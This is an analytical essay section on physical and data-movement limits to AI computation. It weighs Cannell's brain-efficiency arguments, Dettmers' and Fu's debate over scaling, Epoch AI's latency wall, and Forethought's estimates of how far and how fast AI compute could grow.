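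These limits apply to neurons and may not apply to other hardware. The narrowest wires on a modern chip are roughly a tenth as wide as the thinnest axons, and signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in the brain. Evolution couldn't replace ion channels with copper, however inefficient they became. Laughlin himself doubts that there is a hard limit even for brains, and expects diminishing returns instead.

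The biology fits Wolpert's view that evolution strongly favored efficient brains but had to build them from noisy neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, the physicist Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

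### Cannell's minimum for switches, wires and synapses

Cannell argues that the Landauer limit is the wrong standard for a working computer. A transistor holds back electrons with an energy barrier, and heat occasionally carries one over it. The probability of this is about e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E at temperature T, so at an energy close to the Landauer limit, the switch is wrong about half the time. Cannell therefore allows one electronvolt per bit (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), which is 56 times the Landauer limit.

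He gives the error rate at one electronvolt as 10^-25, which would mean about two errors a month on a large chip. But the formula gives about 2 × 10^-17, or around a hundred errors per second on the same chip. An error rate of 10^-25 requires a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts. The correction raises his minimum by only half, because a small increase in the barrier makes errors far rarer.

Most of the energy in Cannell's model goes into wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses one reliable bit's worth of energy to pass the signal to the next. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so sending one bit that far takes 160 femtojoules (1.6 × 10^-13 joules). He rounds this to 100 femtojoules, and allows about 10 if the wire runs at a lower voltage and the chip corrects the resulting errors. The wires in real chips use about the same amount, which he considers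 strong support for the model. He estimates that all of the brain's wiring needs at least about one watt, which implies roughly a million kilometres of wiring carrying ten bits per second.

Cannell makes a separate estimate for synapses, which he compares to devices that multiply an incoming signal by a stored number. Synapses represent numbers by amounts of charge, and a count of N charged particles varies randomly by about √N. Telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) therefore takes about 256^2, or 65,000, particles. Cannell uses a figure of 100,000 particles, at about a tenth of an electronvolt each. For 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, this comes to 0.1 to 1 watt. He assumes the whole brain uses 10 watts, so he concludes that it is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

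Heat makes it hard to save energy by packing parts more tightly. A solid block of circuits produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Channels for coolant solve this, but they push the parts further apart and lengthen the wires. A flat chip is easier to cool, but most of its memory is far from the circuits that use it. Cannell thinks the brain is a good compromise, with slow parts arranged in three dimensions and each synapse storing the number it uses. He expects efficient hardware to become more like the brain.

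### The example of a graphics chip

In 2022 Cannell used Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics chip released that year, to argue that chips had little room left to become more energy-efficient. It has 7.6 × 10^10 transistors, runs at 2.2 billion cycles per second and draws 450 watts. He calculated that each switch uses 3.7 × 10^-17 joules, about 200 times his minimum of one electronvolt. If wires account for 90% of the energy, the transistors themselves use only about 20 times the minimum.

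His figures don't give that result. If every transistor switches in every cycle, the chip makes 1.7 × 10^20 switches per second, and each switch uses 2.7 × 10^-18 joules. That is 17 times his minimum, and would be less than twice the minimum without the wires' share. A commercial chip is very unlikely to be that close to a physical limit.

The unrealistic assumption is that every transistor switches every cycle. *Brain Efficiency* assumes that about half do, while engineers often assume about a tenth for ordinary logic. If a tenth switch, each switch uses 2.7 × 10^-17 joules, and after the same subtraction the transistors use about 17 times the minimum energy. Cannell's conclusion is plausible, though it doesn't follow from his arithmetic. He also treats the energy used in wires as unavoidable, which his critics dispute.

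### Whether wires have a minimum energy per millimetre

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was sympathetic to Cannell's view, wanted experts to check it, and in 2023 he offered a reward for doing so in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. The discussion that followed focused on the wires.

The physicist Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He points out that there is no minimum energy needed to move a bit. For example, all the digital information on Earth travels around the Sun each year using almost no energy. Wires in chips use energy because the chip has to charge and discharge them, and the energy required rises with the square of the voltage.

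Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably at room temperature. Wires need only about 0.7 millivolts, which is already twenty times their thermal noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because a chip with one voltage is far easier to build. The wires therefore run at about 700 times the voltage they need and use about 500,000 times the energy.

This also explains why Cannell's model seemed to fit real chips. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a reader cited measurements of how much charge wires hold in one Intel process. With those measurements, the standard formula gives about 19 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 500 millivolts and 75 at one volt, both within the range that Cannell took as evidence for his tiles. Another reader checked the papers behind the tile model and found that they estimate the energy needed to copy a switch's output to several neighbours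 on an extremely dense chip. For longer wires, the papers use the same formula as Byrnes.

Ege Erdil suggested testing the supposed minimum on an ordinary cable. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), another contestant did this calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. With a one-watt input signal, the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second while losing about 0.9 watts as heat. The next table compares this with the other estimates.

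| Signal path | Femtojoules per bit per millimetre |
|---|---|
| Cannell's tile model, at one electronvolt per nanometre | 160 |
| Thinnest axons, by Cannell's estimate | 100 |
| Intel chip wire at 500 millivolts | 19 |
| Axons with fatty insulation, by Cannell's estimate | 5 |
| Hypothetical carbon nanotube wire, by Cannell's estimate | 0.1 |
| Coaxial cable with an ideal receiver | 0.06 |
| The same chip wire at 0.7 millivolts | 0.00004 |

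Cannell replied that he regretted calling his wire energy fundamental. He had meant a trade-off between energy and space, in which larger signals need less energy to travel but take up more room. The coaxial cable fits this description, since it is more than two centimetres thick and can't be used inside a chip. He still thinks it significant that evolution and engineers reached similar energy requirements with completely different materials. But brains and chips both also depend on switches that must resist thermal noise, which could explain the similarity even if wires have no minimum energy.

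Light can carry signals with little loss over distance, but the equipment at each end uses energy. Cannell cites an optical link that needs 5,000 femtojoules per bit. It uses less energy than a wire needing 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre only beyond five centimetres, which is further than most signals on a chip travel. Light waves are also about a thousand times longer than the electron waves that set the size of his tiles. Byrnes agrees that nobody has a plan for light to replace most of the wiring on a chip.

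He is similarly cautious about low-voltage wires. They would need either billions of converters to raise the voltage at each transistor, or a new kind of switch, such as a microscopic lever that carries the charge of hundreds of electrons. Some of these devices work in the laboratory, but Byrnes isn't "particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial versions. Cannell could therefore be right about the chips of the next few years even though his minimum is wrong. Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman who judged the contest, became much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

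### How much energy bits and synapses need

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil, another of the four prizewinners, challenges the figure of one electronvolt. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine that erases the bit can recover and reuse most of that energy instead of turning it all into heat. The Landauer limit is therefore still the minimum, however reliable the bit is.

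Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, including brains, which do lose all of this energy. He added that Michael Frank and a few graduate students had done almost all the work on reversible computing. Since then, the Ice River test chip has recovered part of its energy, saving around 30%. That is small compared with the factor of 56 at stake, but it means forecasters can't treat the loss as fixed.

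A different problem is that nobody knows how much useful work synapses do. One participant in the prize discussion doubted that the brain could be near a thermodynamic limit, because each spike releases about 10,000 signalling molecules at a synapse and moves thousands of charged atoms, all of which the cell must pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a number, multiplies by it, adjusts it during learning and amplifies the signal. Someone who thinks a synapse performs a single yes-or-no operation would estimate its efficiency very differently.

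The estimate depends heavily on how precise synapses are. Each additional bit of precision requires about four times as many charged particles, so a synapse with 5 bits needs 1/64 as much energy as one with 8. Cannell cites direct measurements averaging about 5 bits in one part of the brain. He argues that the most precise synapses still account for most of the total energy, and that learning needs more precision than using what one has learned.

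DaemonicSigil also objects that the operation needn't use varying amounts of charge. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, for a minimum of about 0.3 electronvolts, whereas Cannell allows thousands. Cannell says this ignores the wires and reliable switches that a real multiplier needs. The two minimums differ by a factor of more than 10,000, almost entirely because of different assumptions about how engineers would build the device.

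### Cooling dense hardware

Cannell overestimates how hard it is to cool the brain because he uses too small a surface area when calculating its temperature. He divides 10 watts by 0.01 square metres and gets 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong sunlight. At that rate, a brain that could lose heat only by radiation would reach about 90°C. But a sphere the size of a brain has a surface area of about 0.05 square metres, for which the same formula gives about −30°C.

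Neither temperature is a good estimate for a real brain or chip, because blood and fans remove heat much faster than radiation does. Cannell explained that he used radiation only as a starting point, to show how hot a device would get without active cooling.

Critics also questioned whether heat stops engineers from making hardware smaller. If a device uses most of its energy in wires, halving its width makes the wires half as long, so they use half the power. The surface shrinks to a quarter, so each square centimetre must release twice as much heat, but the heat has half as far to travel to get out. As a result, the temperature stays about the same.

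Cannell replied that the energy used in synapses doesn't fall when they move closer together. Halving the width therefore quadruples the heat from synapses that each square centimetre releases. Colder coolant would help, and liquid nitrogen could make the temperature difference about a hundred times larger than the one between brain and blood. But refrigeration also uses energy, and for a computer already near the Landauer limit this would cancel the savings from running cold.

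Heat limits how tightly engineers can pack fast circuits in three dimensions. A graphics chip releases nearly a million watts per square metre, thousands of times more than the surface of a brain, and needs a large heatsink and fans to carry the heat away. But a data centre, unlike a brain, doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so its designers can spread the chips out and accept longer connections between them.

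### What a limit on energy per thought would constrain

Even if Cannell is right about conventional hardware, his limit applies to the energy used per operation, not to the total energy supply. The brain evolved in an animal that had to find its own food, which restricted how much power it could use. A one-gigawatt data centre as efficient as a 20-watt brain could run the equivalent of 50 million brains. Cannell estimated that 1,000 graphics chips could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, at about one kilowatt each, if anyone knew the right software. At that rate, a gigawatt would support a million copies.

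The price of energy isn't much of an obstacle. Byrnes pointed out in the prize discussion that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 20 kilowatts it would need cost two dollars an hour. Cannell answered that the world produces less than 5 × 10^12 watts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million such machines. He agreed that the supply of chips would run out long before the supply of power.

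Under Cannell's figures, machines could also think much faster than people. He calculates that an artificial brain with equivalent synapses would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times the brain's speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. Power rises in proportion to speed because each thought would take the same energy at these speeds as at the brain's own. Engineers could not cool the 10-megawatt machine if it were the size of a brain.

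Today's chips can't make this trade so easily. A single graphics chip performs enough operations per second for a brain-sized network but, by Cannell's estimate, has less than a thousandth of the memory the network needs. Connecting a thousand chips provides enough memory, but they run about a thousand copies at human speed instead of one copy a thousand times faster. The limit on speed is how quickly chips can access their memory, which better designs could improve.

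Better algorithms could reduce the number of operations a thought requires. Cannell thinks evolution left little room for this, because the brain recognises things in very few sequential steps, as Yudkowsky noted, and artificial networks trained on images learn features similar to the brain's. Byrnes considers this weak evidence that nobody will find a third method better than both. Cannell himself calls his software argument softer than his hardware one.

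He also limits it to tasks that mattered during evolution, such as vision. He accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and he excludes the methods people have invented for doing physics or designing AI. Those methods matter most for forecasting machines that improve technology, and evolution had almost no time to make brains efficient at using them.

Even living tissue could exceed the limits on human brains. Byrnes imagines warehouses of brains in vats, each far larger than a person could carry, fed by machines and cooled by chilled liquid. Cannell replied that they would take too long to train because neurons are slow. This objection would apply however little energy the neurons used.

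Cannell's argument therefore gives only limited support to his forecast of slow progress after machines reach human level. Byrnes lists several ways machines could improve without more efficient chips, including better code, longer training and more hardware. He expects all of these to be faster than developing a new generation of chips. Cannell answers that more hardware takes time to manufacture. This is true, but the delay depends on factory capacity and would exist even if chips were far from any physical limit.

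A ceiling on efficiency would matter most for machines that carry their own power. Cannell thinks energy use is one reason robots have lagged behind other kinds of AI. A one-kilowatt-hour battery that powered nothing else could run a 700-watt chip for less than an hour and a half, or a 20-watt brain for two days.

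## Moving data within and between AI chips

In Cannell's model, wires use most of a chip's energy. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the work of moving data will also stop AI from becoming much more capable. He is known for methods that let neural networks run on numbers with fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he predicted that larger training runs would be physically feasible for only one or perhaps two more years.

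### Dettmers' argument

Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. To process information usefully, a machine has to gather data from a distance and then combine it in one place. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient, but the data still has to travel. Larger memories respond more slowly than the small ones beside a processor's arithmetic circuits, even when built with the same technology, because they are further away. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that does arithmetic much faster, but its memory could not supply numbers fast enough to make the extra speed useful.

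He also says that the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance, which is too pessimistic. The delay along a plain wire does rise that way, but chip designers add repeaters that make it proportional to length. His main point doesn't depend on the rise being quadratic.

How much arithmetic a chip does for each number it moves depends on the size of the job. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, that each have d rows and d columns. This takes about 2d^3 FLOP, but the chip reads or writes only about 3d^2 numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 600 FLOP on 16-bit numbers in the time its main memory takes to deliver one of them. The chip can therefore work at full speed only if d is at least about 900, because with smaller matrices its arithmetic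 circuits have to wait for data.

Dettmers also claims that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because new ideas in a mature field overlap with old ones and each adds less. For AI, he thinks better graphics chips used to offset this growth in cost. He believes their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers could add only once. These include special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and a shift from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and finally 4 bits. He expects gains from arranging chips better within racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

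His conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition. To count as AGI, a machine must be able to do everything people can, including physical work, which he describes as the largest part of the economy. He expects robots to have a limited effect because data about the physical world is expensive to collect, factories already automate much of their work, and many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. By this definition, a machine that did all of the world's scientific research and office work would not be AGI if it couldn't also do physical tasks such as sewing sleeves onto shirts.

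He thinks a superintelligence would face the same rising costs when it tried to improve itself. He thinks it could fill gaps in what machines do, but could not speed up the manufacture of memory chips or find a much better design than the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. He considers the transformer close to physically optimal but does not calculate the optimum.

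### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, of UC San Diego and Together AI, answered a week later in an essay titled "Yes, AGI Can Happen". In a summary of the essay in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu says that training runs for leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that finished models often use less than 10% when answering questions. He also calls models a lagging indicator of hardware, because those available in late 2025 were trained on older chips and did not yet reflect the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

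The figure for finished models is low because reading memory is slow. Suppose eight H100s hold a model with 100 billion parameters as 16-bit numbers. Reading all the parameters takes about 7.5 milliseconds, and the chips have to do this for every word fragment the model writes. The arithmetic for one fragment takes only about 0.025 milliseconds, so with one user the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. With about 300 users, one reading of the parameters serves everyone, and the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, points out that even a perfectly organised system can't respond faster than it can read its parameters.

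By Fu's figures, going from 20% to full use of the chips would make training at most five times faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computation in the largest runs grew four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, so the gain from perfect software would equal about one year of growth. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers, which Dettmers counts as the last of the one-off features. Some of the unused capacity results from the waiting that Dettmers describes. Programmers can avoid much of this waiting by fetching the next numbers while the chip works on the current ones, but they can't eliminate it when fetching takes longer than the arithmetic.

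Other specialists expect more from software. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that designing models, programs and chips together can compound twofold gains into a hundredfold gain. He says DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit one generation of Nvidia chips. A hundredfold gain would take almost seven successive doublings, and developers can remove each source of waste only once.

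Fu and Dettmers debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling*. Fu said that AI agents could already help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used. This matters for self-improvement. Dettmers considers running large models efficiently a mostly solved problem, with little left for a superintelligence to improve. But if utilisation is really below 10%, a superintelligence could still make large efficiency gains.

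### Dividing one training run among many chips

Fu's utilisation figures measure how much of each chip's capacity is used. Training is also limited by how many chips can work on one model at once. In 2017, the first transformer trained on 8 chips for 12 hours. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips for around two months. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much further this scaling could go.

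Engineers combine four ways of dividing the work:

- In data parallelism, groups of chips process different pieces of text, then pool their corrections before the next update.
- In pipeline parallelism, chips hold different layers of the network and pass results along like stations on an assembly line.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication, which forces them to exchange results after every one or two multiplications.
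- In expert parallelism, chips hold different sub-networks, called experts, and each word fragment goes only to the few experts that a routing program selects.

Combining methods reduces the data that has to move. The Falcon-180B team divided the model's training text 64 ways, its layers 8 ways and its matrices 8 ways, across 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. The traffic from each method grows roughly with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of chips grows with the product of all three numbers.

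However training is divided among chips, they must do the updates one after another, and within each update a layer can't start until the previous layer has produced its results. Adding chips shortens each update only until communication between them takes up most of the time.

Developers can reduce the number of updates by using larger batches. A batch is the text that the network processes before each update. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, just as a larger opinion poll gives a more accurate result, but the gains in accuracy shrink as batches grow. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding text to each batch barely reduces the number of updates needed.

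The critical batch size grows during training and with the scale of the run. Epoch AI cites a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues that puts it at 17.75 × D^0.47 word fragments for a run on D fragments. For GPT-3's 300 billion fragments, the formula gives 4.4 million, close to the 3.2 million that OpenAI used. A run on a thousand times as much text could use batches about 26 times as large, but would still need about 39 times as many updates.

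### The latency wall

These updates have to fit into the time available, which sets a maximum size for the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow three months. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last more than six, because the chips and methods would be out of date by the end. It gives a simplified version of the calculation:

largest number of parameters = training time × batch size / (80 × layers × delay)

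The delay is the time chips take to exchange results after a matrix multiplication, about 9 microseconds. The 80 is the product of four sequential multiplications per layer and 20 word fragments of training text per parameter, a ratio that uses computation efficiently. With 120 layers and batches of four million fragments, the formula gives about 400 trillion parameters. Such a model would need two billion updates, so each could take no more than about 4 milliseconds. The 480 exchanges in each update, at 9 microseconds each, would use all of that time.

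Training this model would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall, because a larger run could not finish in three months even with more chips. Training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, so a batch ten times larger, a run ten times longer or a delay ten times shorter would each raise the wall a hundredfold.

The wall depends more on present equipment than on the speed of light. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, much further than the gap between neighbouring chips. Much of the delay comes from starting and finishing operations on the chips and from passing messages through the network. Engineers could shorten it, but Epoch AI reports that delays improved more slowly between 2017 and 2024 than any other relevant hardware measure.

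Chips start to lose efficiency long before training runs reach the wall, because moving data takes longer than arithmetic. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate, this begins at around 10^28 FLOP, or 2 × 10^28 in Epoch AI's account. Connecting the chips with specialised high-bandwidth links would raise this threshold to about 10^30. The H100 reaches it in smaller runs than its predecessor, the A100, because Nvidia increased the chip's arithmetic speed more than its ability to move data, which is the pattern Dettmers describes.

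The main estimate assumes that batches grow only with the cube root of the number of parameters. A formula that Zhang and colleagues published a few days before the paper appeared lets batches grow faster, and with it training would not lose efficiency until about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The next table compares these limits with the largest published estimate for a training run in 2025, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and shows when runs would reach them if they kept growing four to five times a year.

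| Limit on a three-month run | FLOP | Compared with the largest run of 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency starts to fall, slow growth in batch size | 2 × 10^28 | 40 times larger | Around 2028 |
| The same, with specialised links | 10^30 | 2,000 times larger | 2030 or 2031 |
| Efficiency starts to fall, faster growth in batch size | 3 × 10^30 | 6,000 times larger | 2031 |
| Latency wall | 2 × 10^31 | 40,000 times larger | 2032 or 2033 |

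Even the earliest date is slightly later than the one or two years that Dettmers allowed in December 2025, and lost efficiency makes growth more expensive but doesn't stop it. Electricity might constrain growth before the later limits do. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that the one-to-five-gigawatt data centres companies were discussing for 2030 could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

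The calculation is optimistic in some respects because it leaves out some of the data that real training has to move. It also assumes one way of training. A wider network with fewer layers would need fewer sequential steps, but Epoch AI found little published research on how much performance this would sacrifice. Training on less text per parameter would also help, but would produce a weaker model for the same computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better connections between chips to add no more than two orders of magnitude, so larger gains would have to come from new training methods.

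Serial steps also mean that somebody may be able to pay for the computation in Cotra's estimates before they could finish using it. Her lowest median for a brain-sized network, 10^31 FLOP, is just below the latency wall, and her next ones are far above it. With the same batch size, number of layers and delay, a single run of 10^41 FLOP, the evolution anchor, would take about 20,000 years. A company that could afford that much computation would therefore also need a method with fewer steps in sequence, such as training many smaller models side by side.

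### An earlier forecast of the end

Dettmers had predicted once before that computers would soon reach their limits. In a 2015 blog post subtitled "Why the Singularity Is Nowhere Near", he estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. He multiplied the number of synapses on a neuron by the number of branches that receive signals, as if every synapse had to interact separately with every branch. Any one branch has only a minority of the synapses, so a program could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the totals, which takes far fewer operations.

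Around 2020, Tim Dettmers, commenting as tim_dettmers in an online discussion of AI forecasts, wrote that AGI would be physically impossible with classical computers. He listed several limits, including the size of atoms, the heat that a surface can release, the speed of light and the slowness of large memories. He expected computers to reach all of them "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much. He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking. He saw a small chance that quantum computers would change this between 2035 and 2037.

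He also thought there was a limit to how many chips could usefully work together, because doubling the number sometimes doubled the training time. He expected networks divided into experts to add another one or two orders of magnitude.

The forecast was wrong about how soon progress would stop. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the largest run of 2025 used about 1,600 times as much. Dettmers did not say how he measured capability. If he meant computation, growth has exceeded his two orders of magnitude, but not the larger total that includes the gains from experts. Whichever measure he used, his claim that models would not improve much was wrong, as the models of the next five years showed.

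His test for AGI was also different in 2020. He required a system to answer like a competent person without making silly mistakes, and he did not mention physical work. He said his forecast would be close to a colleague's if silly mistakes were acceptable and the system only had to outperform people on average. Both forecasts of impossibility therefore depend partly on the standard he chose.

Chips improved after 2020 partly through features that Dettmers now lists as one-offs. Nvidia introduced 8-bit arithmetic for training in 2022 and 4-bit arithmetic with its next generation, and neither required components smaller than the atomic limit. His new forecast assumes that there are no more such features to find. He has a good case that number formats have little left to offer, but it is much harder to show that no other kind of improvement exists.

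### The new forecast in 2026

Listed specifications allow a partial test of Dettmers' claim that chips have stopped improving. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 already had 16-bit arithmetic and special circuits for multiplying matrices. The H100 of 2022 performs about 3.4 times as many 16-bit FLOP per joule, so shorter numbers can't explain that gain. However, his claim is about performance per dollar, which also depends on what Nvidia charges.

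The H100's successor, the B200, gives his view more support. It has more than twice the H100's 16-bit speed, but Nvidia achieved this largely by joining two big pieces of silicon in one package. Each piece is only about 14% faster than an H100, and the power limit rose from 700 to 1,000 watts. The small gain in supercomputer efficiency between Frontier and KAIROS also supports his view.

Memory bandwidth has improved faster. Nvidia lists about 22 trillion bytes per second for Rubin, its 2026 design, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. This gain is important if data movement is the main constraint, though Pope says that high-bandwidth memory is "not getting hugely better". Rubin is consistent with Dettmers's view, since he had named better memory as one of the few improvements still to come, but it shows that those improvements can be large.

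His claim that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau has held up less well. The strongest models continued to improve in 2026, most visibly in mathematics. This fits Fu's prediction that the effect of newer hardware would appear later, but it doesn't prove that larger training runs were responsible, because developers also improved their training methods and let models compute for longer before answering.

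The forecast that scaling would end in one or two years can't be judged before the end of 2027, and neither can Dettmers's forecast that rack-level improvements would run out in 2026 or 2027.

If scaling does end then, capability could still rise by other means, as Dettmers' own work illustrates. In January 2026 he described how a small team with 32 graphics chips, and later 96, had trained a coding agent. Generating its practice data for one private collection of software took the equivalent of 19 days on a single chip. On that software, the resulting 32-billion-parameter model matched the larger model that had produced the data. The smaller model depended on the larger one, so this isn't evidence that small teams can advance the frontier alone. But Dettmers also warns that research advances could make the largest clusters a liability. If he is right, a limit on the size of training runs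 only weakly limits what AI can do.

A machine that met his definition of AGI would refute his claim that AGI will never happen, but no amount of time without one would prove it. Progress in mathematics and programming alone can't refute the claim, because his definition also requires machines to do physical work.

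## How much room physics leaves, and how fast it could be used

Dettmers expects hardware progress to run out because engineers have already used most of the improvements he can identify. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, consider only physical limits. They estimate that effective compute could grow by 24 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by 33 using the Sun's entire output. They call the work a rough research note and say they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

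| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Main inputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | A future model's training run, a human lifetime of computation, room to improve on brains | Judgement |
| Better chips | 6 | Landauer limit, bits erased per FLOP, today's efficiency | Physics, a convention and a measurement |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity up 100 times, energy supply up 3,000 times | Judgement for the share, mostly physics for the supply |
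| More chips, powered from space | 9 | The Sun's total output | Physics |

The factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. The unrounded figures for chips and Earth-based energy are 6.5 and 5.5 orders of magnitude, so rounding reduces the product by a factor of ten.

### The room for better chips

The chip estimate takes two divisions:

3 × 10^20 erasures per joule / 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

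3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule / 10^13 FLOP per joule today = 3 × 10^6

The first number is the Landauer limit at room temperature, in bits per joule. The ten erasures are a convention. Davidson and his co-authors count the 8 bits that an operation on 8-bit numbers must erase and allow a couple more for intermediate steps. Takahashi estimates that an operation on 10-bit numbers erases between 10 and about 33 bits, depending on how well the circuit avoids erasure, so the number of erasures is uncertain by a factor of about three.

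Today's figure of 10^13 FLOP per joule seems to be for numbers with fewer bits than the limit assumes. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives figures for a current eight-chip server. The server performs 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and draws about 12 kilowatts, which is 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Using 8-bit numbers for both today's hardware and the limit would raise the room for improvement from 6.5 to about 7 orders of magnitude.

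Ordinary chips could not use most of this room. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that such chips could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. A transistor needs 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit to switch reliably, and they assume that each FLOP requires 30 to 3,000 transistors to switch. If only transistor switching used energy, the maximum would therefore be between 3 × 10^14 and 10^18 FLOP per joule.

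Wires and leaking current lower the estimate further. The charge that a centimetre of wire holds at a given voltage has barely changed in one or two decades, and better insulation could reduce it by at most a factor of four. Ho and colleagues assume that the rest of the chip largely fixes the voltage, and they leave out reversible computing. Either reversible computing or the low-voltage wires that Byrnes described could therefore beat their limit.

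Davidson and his co-authors accept the factor of 200 for present technology. The other four orders of magnitude depend on new kinds of devices that operate close to the Landauer limit, and physics shows only that such devices are possible in principle.

### The 13 orders of magnitude from software

The largest figure in the table does not depend on physics. It comes from comparing Cotra's total of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime with the training run of a future GPT-6. GPT-6 did not exist in February 2025, so its training run was assumed to exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's had exceeded GPT-2's, which implied 10^29 FLOP. A person would then learn with 100,000 times less computation, which suggested at least five orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

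They added 4 to 12 more from an estimate that Davidson had not yet published, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. They argue that brains are not the limit because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what people experience teaches them little, and evolution had to build brains out of living cells by blind search.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but a training run of 10^29 FLOP was probably still some way off. The largest published estimate a year earlier was 200 times smaller, and another year of growth at the usual four to five times would bring it to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, still 40 to 50 times too small. Starting the comparison from a run of that size would reduce the first five orders of magnitude to a little over three. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power moves the same figure by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

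The comparison also measures wasted computation only if the model and the person end up about equally capable. If the model learned far more than any person, the ratio would overstate the waste. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a FLOP in GPT-6 might be more or less useful than one in a brain. A child also starts with an evolved brain, while a neural network starts from random numbers. The genome is small enough that engineers could in principle write an equivalent head start into their software, but nobody knows what that code should contain.

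The reasons for the further 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are better evidence that there is room for improvement than of how much room there is. For example, if people spend a twentieth of their time studying, studying all the time would make them at most 20 times as efficient, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Most of the gain would have to come from learning methods better than the brain's, and no physical law determines how much better a method can be.

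### From distance to speed

A distant limit doesn't imply fast progress toward it. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of graphics chips doubled every 2.7 years over 15 years. At that rate, the factor of 200 would take about 21 years, and the full 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 58 years. Thirteen orders of magnitude of software progress is about 43 doublings, which would take 86 to 130 years at the pace Cotra assumed, one doubling every two to three years.

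The Forethought researchers expect much faster progress toward the physical limits once AI systems do the research themselves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, and builds more chips with the help of robots. Each loop has a delay that more intelligence doesn't immediately remove. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Putting a new chip technology into factories and making enough chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

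If each three-month training run doubled the efficiency of software, 43 doublings would take about eleven years. With a tenfold gain per run, about the same total improvement would take 13 runs, or just over three years. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning an existing model, take much less time than a full run.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how hard each improvement is to find. The Forethought researchers estimate that every doubling of the thinking put into software research yields 1.2 doublings of software progress (range 0.4 to 3.6). In a simple model, AI systems do all the research, the amount they do rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With a yield of 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and all 43 take about nine years. With a yield of 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, so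 the fifth alone takes 64 years and the ceiling has no practical effect. Davidson and colleagues think it about 50% likely that the software loop alone would accelerate.

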